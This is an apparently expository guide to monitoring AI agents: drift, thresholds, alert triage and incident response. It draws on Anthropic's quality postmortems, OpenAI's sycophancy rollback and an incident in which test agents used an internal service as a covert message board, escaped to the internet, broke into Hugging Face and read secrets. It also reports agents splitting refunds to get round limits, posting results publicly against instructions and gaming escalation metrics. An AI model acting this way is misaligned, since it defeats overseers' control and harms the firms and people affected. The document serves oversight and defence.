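After a sudden, lasting change, the new level becomes the baseline once the comparison window contains only data from after the change. The chance of an alarm then returns to the false-alarm rate. With a 30-day window, the retailer has at most 30 days to notice that refusals have risen to 4.5%. Even with fixed limits, it would have about a 30% chance of missing the rise in that time. A gradual change is harder to detect. If refusals rose by 0.1 percentage points a month, no day would look unusual next to the previous 30, but after a year the agent would be refusing 104 requests a day instead of 80. CUSUM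 doesn't solve this if its baseline moves too.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitoring method can both accept legitimate learning and catch every slow change. Their evidence comes from simple simulated agents, and for the repeated runs they replaced the language model with a formula. They acknowledge that their theory assumes independent observations, which their own simulation didn't produce. But the basic point about moving baselines doesn't depend on these details.

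The retailer knows when it changed its own rules, information those charts lack, so it can keep a fixed baseline and renew it only after a documented change. Before switching models, for example, it would run the test set on both versions, and someone would read every case where the decisions differ. If the head of refunds accepts the differences, the new version's results become the baseline. The retailer also keeps the first baseline and compares each later one with it, so that a series of small, reasonable approvals can't add up to a large change nobody approved. When it adds cases to the test set, it should run the old and new sets side by side for a month.

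When a busy Christmas changes the requests for a few weeks, the retailer can compare each request type separately and does not need to renew the baseline.

### The same refusal rate by a different route

An agent can also drift without changing any of these rates. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that approves 73% of credit applications before and after a change, but for different reasons that someone could later exploit. Similarly, the refund agent might still refuse 4% of requests after it stops opening photographs.

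*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes measuring changes in how an agent works as well as in its results. It compares how often the agent uses each tool in different periods, and counts how many edits would turn one sequence of tool calls into another. These measures are useful, but the paper combines 12 measures into one index, in which those for tool use together count for only 25%. The index could hide a large change in one measure, so it is better to chart the important ones separately. For the refund agent, the most important is probably the share of damage claims above $100 in which it opened the photograph before deciding. This share should be close to 100%.

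*Recursive Governance* also suggests tracking shifts in the agent's written reasoning. It treats a large, lasting shift as a reason for review, not as proof of what drove the agent's decisions. This is sensible because written reasons often leave something out.

### Declines in Claude's quality in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has twice published detailed accounts of drift that its checks missed. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in how the company ran its models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to the software and instructions around the model in Claude Code and two related products.

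| Change | Began | Fix or reversal | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| A fault affected how models chose the next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9–18 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
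| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| New instructions told Claude Code to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic rarely gives the exact day it found a fault, so the last column is an upper limit on the detection delay. The server fix also took until 18 September to reach every platform. For the first fault, users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the fault began.

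In the 2025 faults, Anthropic had altered the systems that ran the models, but the models had the same names and, as far as the account shows, the same training. "A changed model version" therefore doesn't quite describe these faults, and asking for a dated version would not have protected a customer.

Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so they looked like random variation. The server fault at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.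 Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two. A dated list of every change, kept next to the charts, would make such connections easier to spot.

Anthropic's remedies include using more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. A test set that runs only on separate test servers can't detect a fault in how live requests reach the production servers.

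The 2026 cases show other gaps. Anthropic reduced reasoning deliberately, after its tests had shown only slightly worse results and much less waiting, but users disagreed with the tradeoff. The bug that deleted reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Weeks of testing had shown no measured decline from the instruction to write less. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

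The company now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to these instructions and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. For the refund agent, the equivalents would be test cases in which a customer leaves a conversation and resumes it hours later, and a test system that runs exactly the instructions and software customers get.

In both years, user complaints led Anthropic to the faults, but the company says it couldn't at first distinguish those complaints from normal variation in feedback. Control charts and CUSUM are designed to make that distinction. Neither account mentions whether Anthropic applied them to complaints. They might have shortened the delay, although complaints also rise for reasons unrelated to quality, such as news coverage. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April, nine days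 before Anthropic published its explanation.

Customers who waited for Anthropic to report the server fault learned of it late. Willison (2025) quoted the company's notice on 9 September, 35 days after the fault began. A customer's own daily tests might not have found it much sooner. When 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, about three of 400 daily test cases would have been affected, too few to stand out from the dozen decisions that change anyway. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, about 64 would have been affected. Splitting results by user might have helped find the fault earlier, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

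A test set would have been more likely to detect the 4 March change, because it applied to every session that used the default setting. But the loss of quality was small in Anthropic's own tests, so a customer would probably have noticed that the agent was writing less reasoning before noticing that quality had dropped.

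## Setting the threshold, the owner and the required action

Control charts and test sets can show that the refund agent has changed, but the retailer still has to decide in advance how large a change requires action, who must act and what they must do. Financial auditors have judged similar decisions for decades, because US law has required public companies to keep internal accounting controls since 1977.

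### How auditors judge a review

In a management review, a manager compares recorded figures with expected ones and investigates the large differences. Someone who checks a dashboard of refusals and escalations does much the same thing. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), explains how auditors should test such reviews. The alert concerns financial statements and creates no new rules.

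Auditors have to look at the "criteria for investigation", meaning how large a difference must be before the manager investigates it. PCAOB compares this threshold with materiality, which is roughly the size of error that would matter to an investor. A review that investigates only differences close to that size is less precise than one with a lower threshold, partly because small errors add up. Suppose the invented retailer can bear a loss of $10,000 a day and investigates any single problem that costs $9,000 or more. Two $6,000 problems on the same day would cost it $12,000, and neither would be investigated. The threshold therefore has to be well below the loss the firm can bear.

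The PCAOB also considers a review more precise if managers carry it out consistently, use detailed figures instead of totals, and measure something directly related to the risk. The retailer's total escalation rate lacks this detail, so a change in the mix of requests can hide a fall in the rate for particular types of request.

In PCAOB's worked example, the controllers of a company's four branches compare expenses each month with the forecast and the previous year. They investigate differences above a threshold set by the chief financial officer and discuss the results with that officer. The auditor assesses whether the threshold is low enough and whether everyone involved is competent, then repeats the analysis for selected months to see if it turns up the same differences. Because the chief financial officer sets the threshold, the controllers don't decide how much they have to investigate,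 an advantage PCAOB doesn't mention.

According to PCAOB, a signature on a review is little or no evidence that the review works. An auditor also can't infer from a lack of detected errors that a control works. Someone judging the retailer should instead pick a few days when a figure crossed its threshold and trace each one to the corrective action. An auditor's approval isn't conclusive either. According to a report on PCAOB's 2010 inspections, the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls in 46 of the 309 audits covered (15%).

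### Guidance from risk managers and AI frameworks

The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010) is a professional body's guide to metrics that track a risk. In its main example, a company usually has between 50 and 100 open complaints a month. At 100, local managers have to act. At 120, the division's managers also hear about it, and at 150, general management does too. The institute wants every resulting action plan to have an owner, a person to carry it out, and a completion date.

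The example's weakness is that each level adds a more senior reader but no new action. Complaints could climb from 100 to 150, and three layers of management could see the rise without having to do anything new. The retailer should also require a stronger action at each level.

The institute advised collecting at least six months of data, and preferably a year, before setting thresholds, though it has since updated its guidance. Six months is too long to wait when an agent pays out money from its first day. The retailer can start with thresholds based on the loss it could bear and revise them as data comes in.

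AI frameworks have begun to address thresholds too. NIST's *Manage*, part of a playbook for the US AI Risk Management Framework, calls for firms to set thresholds for bypassing or deactivating an AI system, assign people to do it, and set criteria for putting the system back into use. NIST suggests no numbers or deadlines, and it is revising the framework. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published version 1.0 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It covers alert thresholds and interventions matched to the risk, according to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*.

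### Three ways to choose the number

A firm can start from the harm it could tolerate and work backwards. Under its original rule, the invented retailer acts if the agent escalates fewer than 6% of a day's requests, or 120 instead of the usual 180. At worst, each of the 60 missing escalations is a $200 payment that the agent should have left to a human. That comes to $12,000 a day, or $500 an hour. But the retailer counts only full days, and the head of refunds then has until 10 a.m. to act:

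> largest loss before the action = loss per hour × (hours until the count is complete + hours until the action takes effect)
>
> $500 × (24 + 10) = $17,000

The real loss would probably be much smaller, because many of those claims would have been valid. If the finance director accepts $17,000 as the worst case, the retailer can keep the 6% threshold. However, if the rate fell to 6.1% and stayed there, it would never cross the threshold and could cost almost as much every day, so the retailer also needs a warning level closer to the normal rate.

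That level can be based on normal variation. When the escalation rate is adjusted to the usual mix of requests, control limits of three standard errors are about 7.2% and 10.8%. A rate outside these limits means something has probably changed, though the change may be harmless. This method assumes that past behaviour was acceptable. In the institute's example, 100 open complaints count as normal only because the company has had that many before.

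The retailer could also set the threshold so that it produces only as many alerts as staff can read. Staff time is easy to measure, but it doesn't affect how many mistakes the agent makes.

The methods can conflict. Suppose the finance director will accept a worst-case loss of at most $5,000. Over 34 hours, that allows about 18 missing escalations a day, which puts the threshold at 8.1%. Chance alone would take the rate below 8.1% about once every 13 days. Lowering the threshold to 7.2% would prevent most of these false alarms but allow a worst-case loss above the director's $5,000 limit.

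It would be better to keep the $5,000 and permanently cut the agent's own limit from $200 to $100. This halves the most that each missing escalation can cost. The retailer can then allow 35 a day, which corresponds to a threshold of 7.2%, where false alarms are rare.

The retailer should adjust capacity before changing either of the others. If staff can't handle the alerts that the loss limit requires, it can hire people, improve the detector or give the agent less to do. If it decides to loosen the threshold anyway, the finance director should sign for the larger possible loss, because an overworked analyst has no authority to accept it.

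### When one event is enough

Some events require action the first time they happen. The payment system is supposed to reject any refund above $200 from the agent, so if one goes through, the limit has failed and the next refund could be for any amount. Reported as a rate, one payment in 1,740 is 0.06%, which would be easy to miss on most dashboards. Action is also required the first time an agent changes its own log or sends an unauthorised message to an outside organisation, like the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The Institute of Operational Risk suggests showing zero-tolerance metrics as red or green, with no amber.

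A threshold of one suits events that staff can confirm from records, such as a $340 payment that appears on the bank statement. But software that looks for possible attempts to get round the limit will often be wrong. If it wrongly flagged 2% of runs and every flag stopped the agent, the agent would stop needlessly about 40 times a day. A flag should therefore send the run to a person, and a confirmed event should stop the agent.

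### Forty-two alerts a day

Suppose the retailer has a detector that checks all 2,000 daily runs for the agent getting round a denial, as it did with the split refund. Two runs a day really contain this violation. The detector catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs:

> real alerts = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
>
> false alerts = 1,998 × 0.02 ≈ 40
>
> share of alerts that are real = 1.8 ÷ 41.8 ≈ 4%

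A reviewer needs about 10 minutes for each alert, because they have to link payments across runs. The 42 alerts therefore take seven hours. The analyst already spends three hours and 20 minutes on the daily review, so the two jobs no longer fit into one working day. On roughly one day in ten, there will be more than 50 alerts.

Most of the alerts are false because violations are rare, not because the detector is especially bad. Even a small error rate on the 1,998 runs without violations produces far more alerts than the two runs with them. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of the runs without violations. If a vendor advertises a 90% catch rate without the false alarm rate, the buyer can't estimate how many alerts staff will have to review.

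The retailer could make the detector stricter, or run a second check on each alert before a person sees it. These are invented results for both:

| Arrangement | Violations caught, out of 2 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1.8 | 40 | 4% | 7 hours |
| Stricter detector that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.5% | 1.2 | 10 | 11% | 1 hour 52 minutes |
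| Second check that keeps 90% of real alerts and 10% of false ones | 1.6 | 4 | 29% | 56 minutes |
| The same second check, if half the false alerts always fool it | 1.6 | 22 | 7% | 3 hours 56 minutes |

The second check saves more time than the stricter detector and misses fewer violations. But the retailer now misses one about every two and a half days instead of every five. Someone should regularly read a few of the alerts that the check discards.

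How well a second check works depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the detector. A program that adds up all the payments for an order in the bank's records uses new evidence, so it could plausibly achieve the 56 minutes. Running the same model on the same transcript again would probably give a result closer to the last row.

Some firms have far more alerts than this. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) reports that Nasdaq's AI for monitoring share trading can generate hundreds of alerts per second, and that teams assess each one. Even 100 a second would be 360,000 an hour, so either such peaks are very short or software closes nearly all the alerts. The article acknowledges that surges can overwhelm the teams.

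### An owner who can stop the agent

An accurate alert achieves little if several teams receive it and none has to deal with it. At a global bank that Lanzolla and colleagues studied, some fraud alerts stayed unresolved because no group clearly owned the next step. Customer service staff sometimes contacted clients about alerts the fraud team hadn't yet checked. The bank gave fraud analysts clearer authority to close weak alerts, made fraud operations responsible for passing on confirmed cases quickly, and brought in customer service only after the fraud review. The article doesn't name the bank or measure the improvement, so it is stronger evidence that unclear ownership causes problems than that these changes fix them.

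For a refund above the limit, the invented retailer might define the owner like this:

> The operations duty manager owns this control. If the duty manager does not respond within five minutes, the software calls the head of refunds, who is the deputy. Either may lower the agent's limit or stop its payments without asking anyone. If neither acts within 15 minutes, the payment system sets the limit to $0.

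The duty manager is a better owner here than the head of refunds because a duty manager is always on shift, even at 3 a.m. The PCAOB asks whether the person who performs a control has both authority and competence, so the duty manager also needs to understand what the alert means. The software has to permit the duty manager to act, in addition to any written policy that grants the authority.

One person should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone, because delay does more harm than a mistaken stop. The agent's payments could reach $14,500 an hour, whereas stopping it needlessly for an hour would delay about 70 refunds. Restarting it should require a second person's agreement.

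Owners may still hesitate to stop the agent, especially if their managers judge them on how quickly customers get their money. The finance team should therefore have the power to stop it too, although the duty remains with the owner.

The default action applies when nobody answers an alert. Without one, the agent carries on as if someone had decided that all was well. The default should be easy to reverse and require no judgement. A $0 limit meets both conditions, because the agent can still prepare cases for staff and customers only have to wait. Stopping some agents is dangerous. A hospital that uses an agent to assign beds, for example, would need a default that hands the work to staff or to a simpler backup system, an option NIST mentions.

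Stopping the refund agent for a whole day would also be expensive. If staff need five minutes for each of the 1,740 payments, they have 145 hours of extra work, a full day for about 18 people. The retailer also needs milder actions, such as a temporary limit of $50.

### Actions that someone can check

Many procedures tell the owner to "investigate as appropriate". A manager who glances at the dashboard for 30 seconds has complied. A usable action has a verb, an object and a time limit:

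| Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|
| Investigate as appropriate | Read 50 of the day's refusals by 1 p.m. and record every wrong one |
| Monitor closely | Read 100 random payments a day instead of 50 for the next 14 days |
| Escalate to management | Phone the head of refunds within five minutes |
| Consider pausing the agent | Set the agent's limit to $0 within 15 minutes |

Months later, an auditor could find out from the logs whether someone had done any of the things in the right-hand column.

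The retailer can decide on the first step in advance, even for an unfamiliar problem, because lowering the agent's limit reduces the loss whatever the cause. Nobody can know in advance what repair the problem will require, so the retailer can leave the diagnosis to people.

Occasionally the fixed action will be plainly wrong, and staff who have no alternative will probably ignore the rule. The rule should let the owner choose a different action before the deadline, provided they record the reason and tell the finance director.

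### A control sheet for the refund agent

This invented sheet applies these choices to five metrics. The refusal and escalation rates cover a full day and are adjusted to the usual mix of requests.

| Metric | Warning level | Action level | Owner | Deadline | Action | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals (usually 4%) | Below 2.7% or above 5.3% | 2% or less, or 6% or more | Head of refunds | 10 a.m. the next day | If low, cut the agent's limit to $50. If high, send every refusal to staff before the customer hears. | Staff have read 50 of the day's decisions and found the cause, and any fix has passed the test set |
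| Escalations (usually 9%) | Below 7.2% or above 10.8% | Below 6% | Head of refunds | 10 a.m. the next day | Cut the agent's limit to $50 | The head of refunds has read 50 of that day's transcripts and recorded the cause, and any fix has passed the test set |
| Refunds above $200, adding together all payments for one order | One attempt that the payment system rejects | One payment that goes through | Operations duty manager | 15 minutes | Set the agent's limit to $0 | The payment system rejects a test refund of $201 and a second $101 refund for the same order |
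| Payments whose reason cites no rule or no evidence | One in a day | 18 in a day (about 1%) | Lead developer | Two hours | Switch the payment system from flagging these payments to blocking them | 300 test payments in a row have complete reasons |
| Missing logs | One run missing from the log | One payment with no log record | Operations duty manager | 15 minutes | Set the agent's limit to $0 | New test runs all appear in the log, and staff have checked every unlogged payment against the bank's records |

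When a metric reaches its warning level, the refund quality analyst reads up to 50 of the runs concerned by 1 p.m. the next day and records the cause. When it reaches its action level, the software carries out the required action if the owner and deputy both miss the deadline. Someone other than the owner confirms that the condition for resuming has been met.

The action levels for refusals are based on how much harm the retailer will tolerate. At 6%, the agent refuses 40 more customers than usual, and the retailer has decided not to risk turning away that many honest people in a day. A rise in escalations has only a warning level because it takes up staff time but doesn't put unauthorised payments through. If staff fell behind, the retailer would need an action level for escalations too.

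The original escalation rule allowed the agent's limit to return to $200 once the head of refunds had recorded a reason for the fall. The new condition prevents them from writing "model update" and restoring the limit without fixing anything.

The number of test payments, 300, comes from the rule of three. If all 300 have complete reasons, the true share of payments without complete reasons is probably below the 1% action level.

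When logs are missing, the possible loss depends on how often the software compares payments with log records. If it compares them hourly, the agent could make unlogged payments for up to 75 minutes before the deadline, and these could total up to about $18,000. Comparing them every five minutes would cut the possible loss to under $5,000.

The warnings for refusals and escalations should take little of the analyst's time. If the rates vary no more than the formula predicts, chance will produce about two false warnings a year across both rates, each taking the analyst 100 minutes. Most of the work will come from alerts about individual runs.

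### Raising a threshold to silence alerts

After a month of 42 alerts a day, the analyst will want fewer. The stricter detector would cut the queue to 11 alerts a day, but it would also catch 1.2 violations a day instead of 1.8. Nobody would notice that drop, because missed violations don't appear in the queue.

Some thresholds do need loosening. The Institute of Operational Risk warns that thresholds set too tightly produce false alerts until people ignore all alerts. It treats threshold changes as common, particularly for new metrics, but wants a clear procedure for who can propose and who must approve them. At one bank that Lanzolla and colleagues interviewed, any exception to the AI controls on lending needed explicit approval from both the business and the risk staff.

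The retailer could let an owner tighten a threshold alone but require the finance director's approval to loosen one. The request should list the alerts from the past 90 days that the proposed threshold would have removed and state how many were real. If it would have removed 300 false alerts and no real ones, the change is probably sensible. If two of the removed alerts were real split refunds, the finance director can weigh missing them against having fewer alerts to review.

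The institute also recommends reporting metrics that have stayed within their limits for a long time, because the limits may be too loose.

### Numbers that staff and agents learn to satisfy

People can also avoid a breach by managing the number rather than changing the threshold. The Institute of Operational Risk describes managers who let a problem grow until it almost reaches the limit and then bring it back down. It suggests an extra alert if, for example, more than four readings in a year come within 10% of the threshold. The count of four suits monthly reports and would need adjusting for daily ones.

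An agent can produce the same effect without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a developer is tired of questions about low escalation rates and instructs the agent to escalate at least 7% of requests. The agent could comply by escalating easy claims and settling the difficult ones itself. The escalation rate would then look healthy even though oversight had got worse.

The retailer should therefore keep thresholds out of the agent's instructions and training. It should also track a second measure that is hard for the agent to meet in the same way, such as the share of escalations that staff considered unnecessary. Reading a random sample of completed cases also helps, because the agent can't choose which ones the analyst sees.

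### The ChatGPT update that testers doubted

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the full release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, partly through thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI was thus judging the model partly by a kind of feedback it had trained the model to earn. The good result was weaker evidence than it appeared,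 since users may give an answer a thumbs-up because it flatters them.

Before the update's release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. Some safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the testers' impressions could not block one. OpenAI weighed those impressions against good test results and positive reactions from users, and released the update. Willison (2025) argued on his blog that the biggest mistake was trusting the automated results over the testers.

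OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company sensibly made a quick partial change before the slower full one, and the refund agent's temporary $50 limit serves a similar purpose.

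OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user tests look good. That would give testers' doubts more force, but the published commitment doesn't specify how many doubts are enough, who must act on them or how long a launch has to wait. A firm with ten testers could write a fuller rule:

> If two or more testers independently report that the model's behaviour seems wrong, the release manager postpones the launch by 48 hours. During that time, two people who did not build the update read 200 conversations and write down what the testers noticed. The head of safety decides whether the launch goes ahead and records the reason.

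Such a rule could hold up good releases, since testers may object just because they dislike change, but even several needless two-day delays a year seem acceptable for a product with so many users. If each tester wrongly objects to 5% of good updates, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of the ten object to a given good update is about 9%. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, and at that pace the rule would cause one needless delay about every two years. Delays would be more frequent if the testers talked to each other.

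Postponing the release might not have exposed the sycophancy, because the testers were mainly concerned about tone. But the problem became clear within two days of the full release, so two people reading conversations to find out what felt wrong would have had a reasonable chance of spotting it.

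## Responding to alerts and testing that the response works

A control sheet lists an owner, an action and a deadline, but people and software still have to carry the action out. Suppose that at 2:03 p.m. the invented refund agent pays a second $170 on order 90311. The order's total is now $340, above the $200 the agent may pay by itself, and the log contains no approval. The retailer's response takes just over four hours:

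| Time | Step | What happens | Can software do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:04 p.m. | Alert | Software adds up the payments for the order and calls the operations duty manager | Yes |
| 2:07 p.m. | Acknowledgement | The duty manager accepts the alert | No, but software calls the deputy if nobody accepts by 2:09 |
| 2:12 p.m. | Triage | The duty manager finds both payments in the payment provider's records, and no approval | Only fetching the records |
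| 2:14 p.m. | Containment | The duty manager sets the agent's limit to $0 | Yes |
| 2:15 p.m. | Preservation | Software suspends deletion and copies the transcript, the payment records and the agent's settings | Yes |
| 3:30 p.m. | Notice | Customers whose refunds are waiting get an email. The head of refunds tells the finance director about this refund and three similar ones from the past 30 days | Only the emails |
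| 5:30 p.m. | Repair | The lead developer finishes changing the payment system so that it adds up all payments for an order | No |
| 6:10 p.m. | Resumption | A finance manager confirms that the system rejects the test refunds, and the head of refunds restores the $200 limit | Only the test refunds |

Security teams have long followed similar steps. *IR-4 Incident Handling*, a copy of NIST's control, lists preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication (removing the cause) and recovery.

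Acknowledgement is timed separately because an alert that nobody opens for ten minutes needs a different remedy from one that takes ten minutes to investigate. In triage, the duty manager only has to confirm that the payments happened and that more could follow. Finding out why the agent split the refund can take hours, and the agent shouldn't make payments to customers in the meantime.

Containment has to reach every copy of the agent. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible. It then found another, little-used version and shut that down on 29 July. If the retailer's agent also handles requests from a phone app, a limit set on the website would not apply to payments made through the app, but a limit in the payment system would cover both.

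Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that posted its results on a public code site despite instructions to post them only to an internal chat. Staff closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

Staff should copy the records before repairing anything, because a repair can destroy evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys in files they had preserved from an outside account the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after a break-in at the company, which helped show that both companies were investigating the same incident.

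Notice needs a separate deadline, as the delays in Philadelphia and Australia showed. The retailer can keep the first message short, but it should say what happened, what it has stopped and when it will write again.

The decision to resume depends on a good test of the repair. OpenAI rebuilt a compromised internal service on 6 July, and three early attempts by agents to reach outside addresses through it failed. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. The retailer's two test refunds, one of $201 and one that takes an order past $200, have the same weakness because they test only for the known fault. The finance manager should add a few variations on these refunds, such as one claim paid through two orders.

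### What a wrong automatic stop costs

In the ten minutes between the alert and the stop, the agent could have made about 12 more payments, worth up to $2,400. Software could have set the limit to $0 at 2:04 p.m., because the alert only required adding two payments. The alert could still have been false, for example if a supervisor had approved the second payment but the approval reached the log late.

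If the duty manager spots the mistake and restores the limit within 15 minutes, about 18 refunds are slightly late. But if the stop happens at 11 p.m. and the second person needed for a restart arrives at 8 a.m., about 650 refunds are late, assuming requests arrive evenly through the day. Most of the harm from a wrong stop therefore comes from a slow restart. A retailer that wants automatic stops at night also needs someone available then to approve a restart.

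A simple calculation helps to decide which alerts should stop the agent automatically. Let p be the share of alerts that are real, L the extra loss if a real fault continues while a person checks, and C the cost of a false stop. An automatic stop is worth it on average if:

> p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose each late refund costs $2 in extra customer service, so a 15-minute false stop costs $36, and a real fault costs $500 while the duty manager investigates. The automatic stop is worth it if more than 7% of alerts are real. Only about 4% of alerts were real for the earlier detector of agents getting around a denial, so its alerts should go to a person. If a false stop lasts nine hours and costs about $1,300, more than 72% of alerts have to be real to justify stopping automatically.

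The calculation uses averages, so it suits frequent, small losses. A firm that could not survive the worst case should stop the agent on weaker evidence.

### Four warnings before OpenAI stopped its tests

In the Hugging Face incident, warnings arrived but no rule required a stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, explains that the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and, for many tasks, from one another, but they used Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, to leave messages for other agents and to reach the internet.

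OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning. They covered many training runs of its most advanced models and most internal use of coding agents, but "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Staff and ordinary security software still picked up several warnings, which OpenAI describes in its technical report:

| Date | Warning | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
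| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the message board | Agents kept using it |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that they did not need to stop the test | Heavy agent activity knocked Artifactory out on 4 July |
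| 5 July | An alert during the outage | Staff rebuilt Artifactory and restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July | Agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert about unusual use of login permissions | Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC | By 14:43 UTC, agents had begun reading 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets |

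The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders had worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network, so better detection would have added little. They judged that the test could continue. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage still didn't appreciate that the message board existed or what it meant. If each new alert had automatically included the earlier findings about Artifactory, the leaders would at least have had the chance to connect the two.

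On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI's report says they did so "shortly after investigating the initial alert", which is hard to judge without the timetable at the back. Reviewers of a firm's response should ask for clock times.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI set a rule for the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors. The staff it pages are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had classed the 27 June alert as severe, the responders would have had to pause the test, because the alert was real. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come more than two hours before the agents began reading the secrets.

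The rule still depends on staff following it. OpenAI said in August that it was working on a way to end tests automatically if paged staff don't respond. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, a safeguard that pauses activity when nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes was still in development in late October. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can already pause the affected work automatically.

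Thirty minutes would be too long for the refund agent, which could pay out up to $7,250 in that time. The retailer's 15-minute limit halves that amount, and the software acts if nobody else has by then.

### How OpenAI's monitoring changed between March and October

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that reviewed its employees' sessions with coding agents after they ended. According to IT Brief UK, no real conversation triggered the highest level of alert during the reported period, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many of them from deliberate internal tests. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported themselves, but this is a fairly easy test because employees report the behaviour they notice.

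Reviewing a session afterwards suits short tasks, but it would have given no warning during Anthropic's cybersecurity runs, which each lasted many hours. OpenAI's July post describes a different monitor for long-running agents. It follows the whole session, can pause it and alerts the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This is quick, but it leaves the decision to the user, whose work is on hold until the agent resumes.

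On 29 October, OpenAI described a larger system with up to four stages. In NDTV Profit's description, lightweight classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the case. For sensitive work, a further check compares the transcript with network logs and other records before the system alerts a person. High-priority alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes where paging is switched on.

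OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the first stage passed. If the classifiers miss ten runs with the same fault, there is a 40% chance that at least one of those runs reaches the reviewer this way (1 − 0.95^10). OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding sessions skip the first stage and go straight to the reviewer.

The company gave two results:

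| | Replay of the Hugging Face incident | Real case in September |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | OpenAI ran its new monitors on the behaviour recorded in July | A model in training reached the internet from an environment meant to be sealed |
| Alert | About 30 minutes after the agents first escaped | Within 15 minutes |
| Human response | Not tested | A person began reviewing it 3 minutes later |
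| Outcome | The alert came more than 30 hours before the real break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI paused its most advanced reinforcement learning |

These are OpenAI's own figures. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent check of the replay and that OpenAI gives no detection rates. OpenAI had also used its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising the behaviour seen in July, so the replay tested them on a case already used to improve them.

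In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said it believed that the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity". A replay can't show what they would have done with that time. In June, responders received a correct alert, investigated it and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule makes a different decision more likely, and a drill could provide some evidence of that.

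The September case is better evidence because the monitor, the agent and the responder were all working under real conditions. Eighteen minutes from breach to human review is a large improvement on July. But this is a single case that the company chose to publish, and it doesn't show how many others the monitors missed. The response was also disruptive. The Tribune reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

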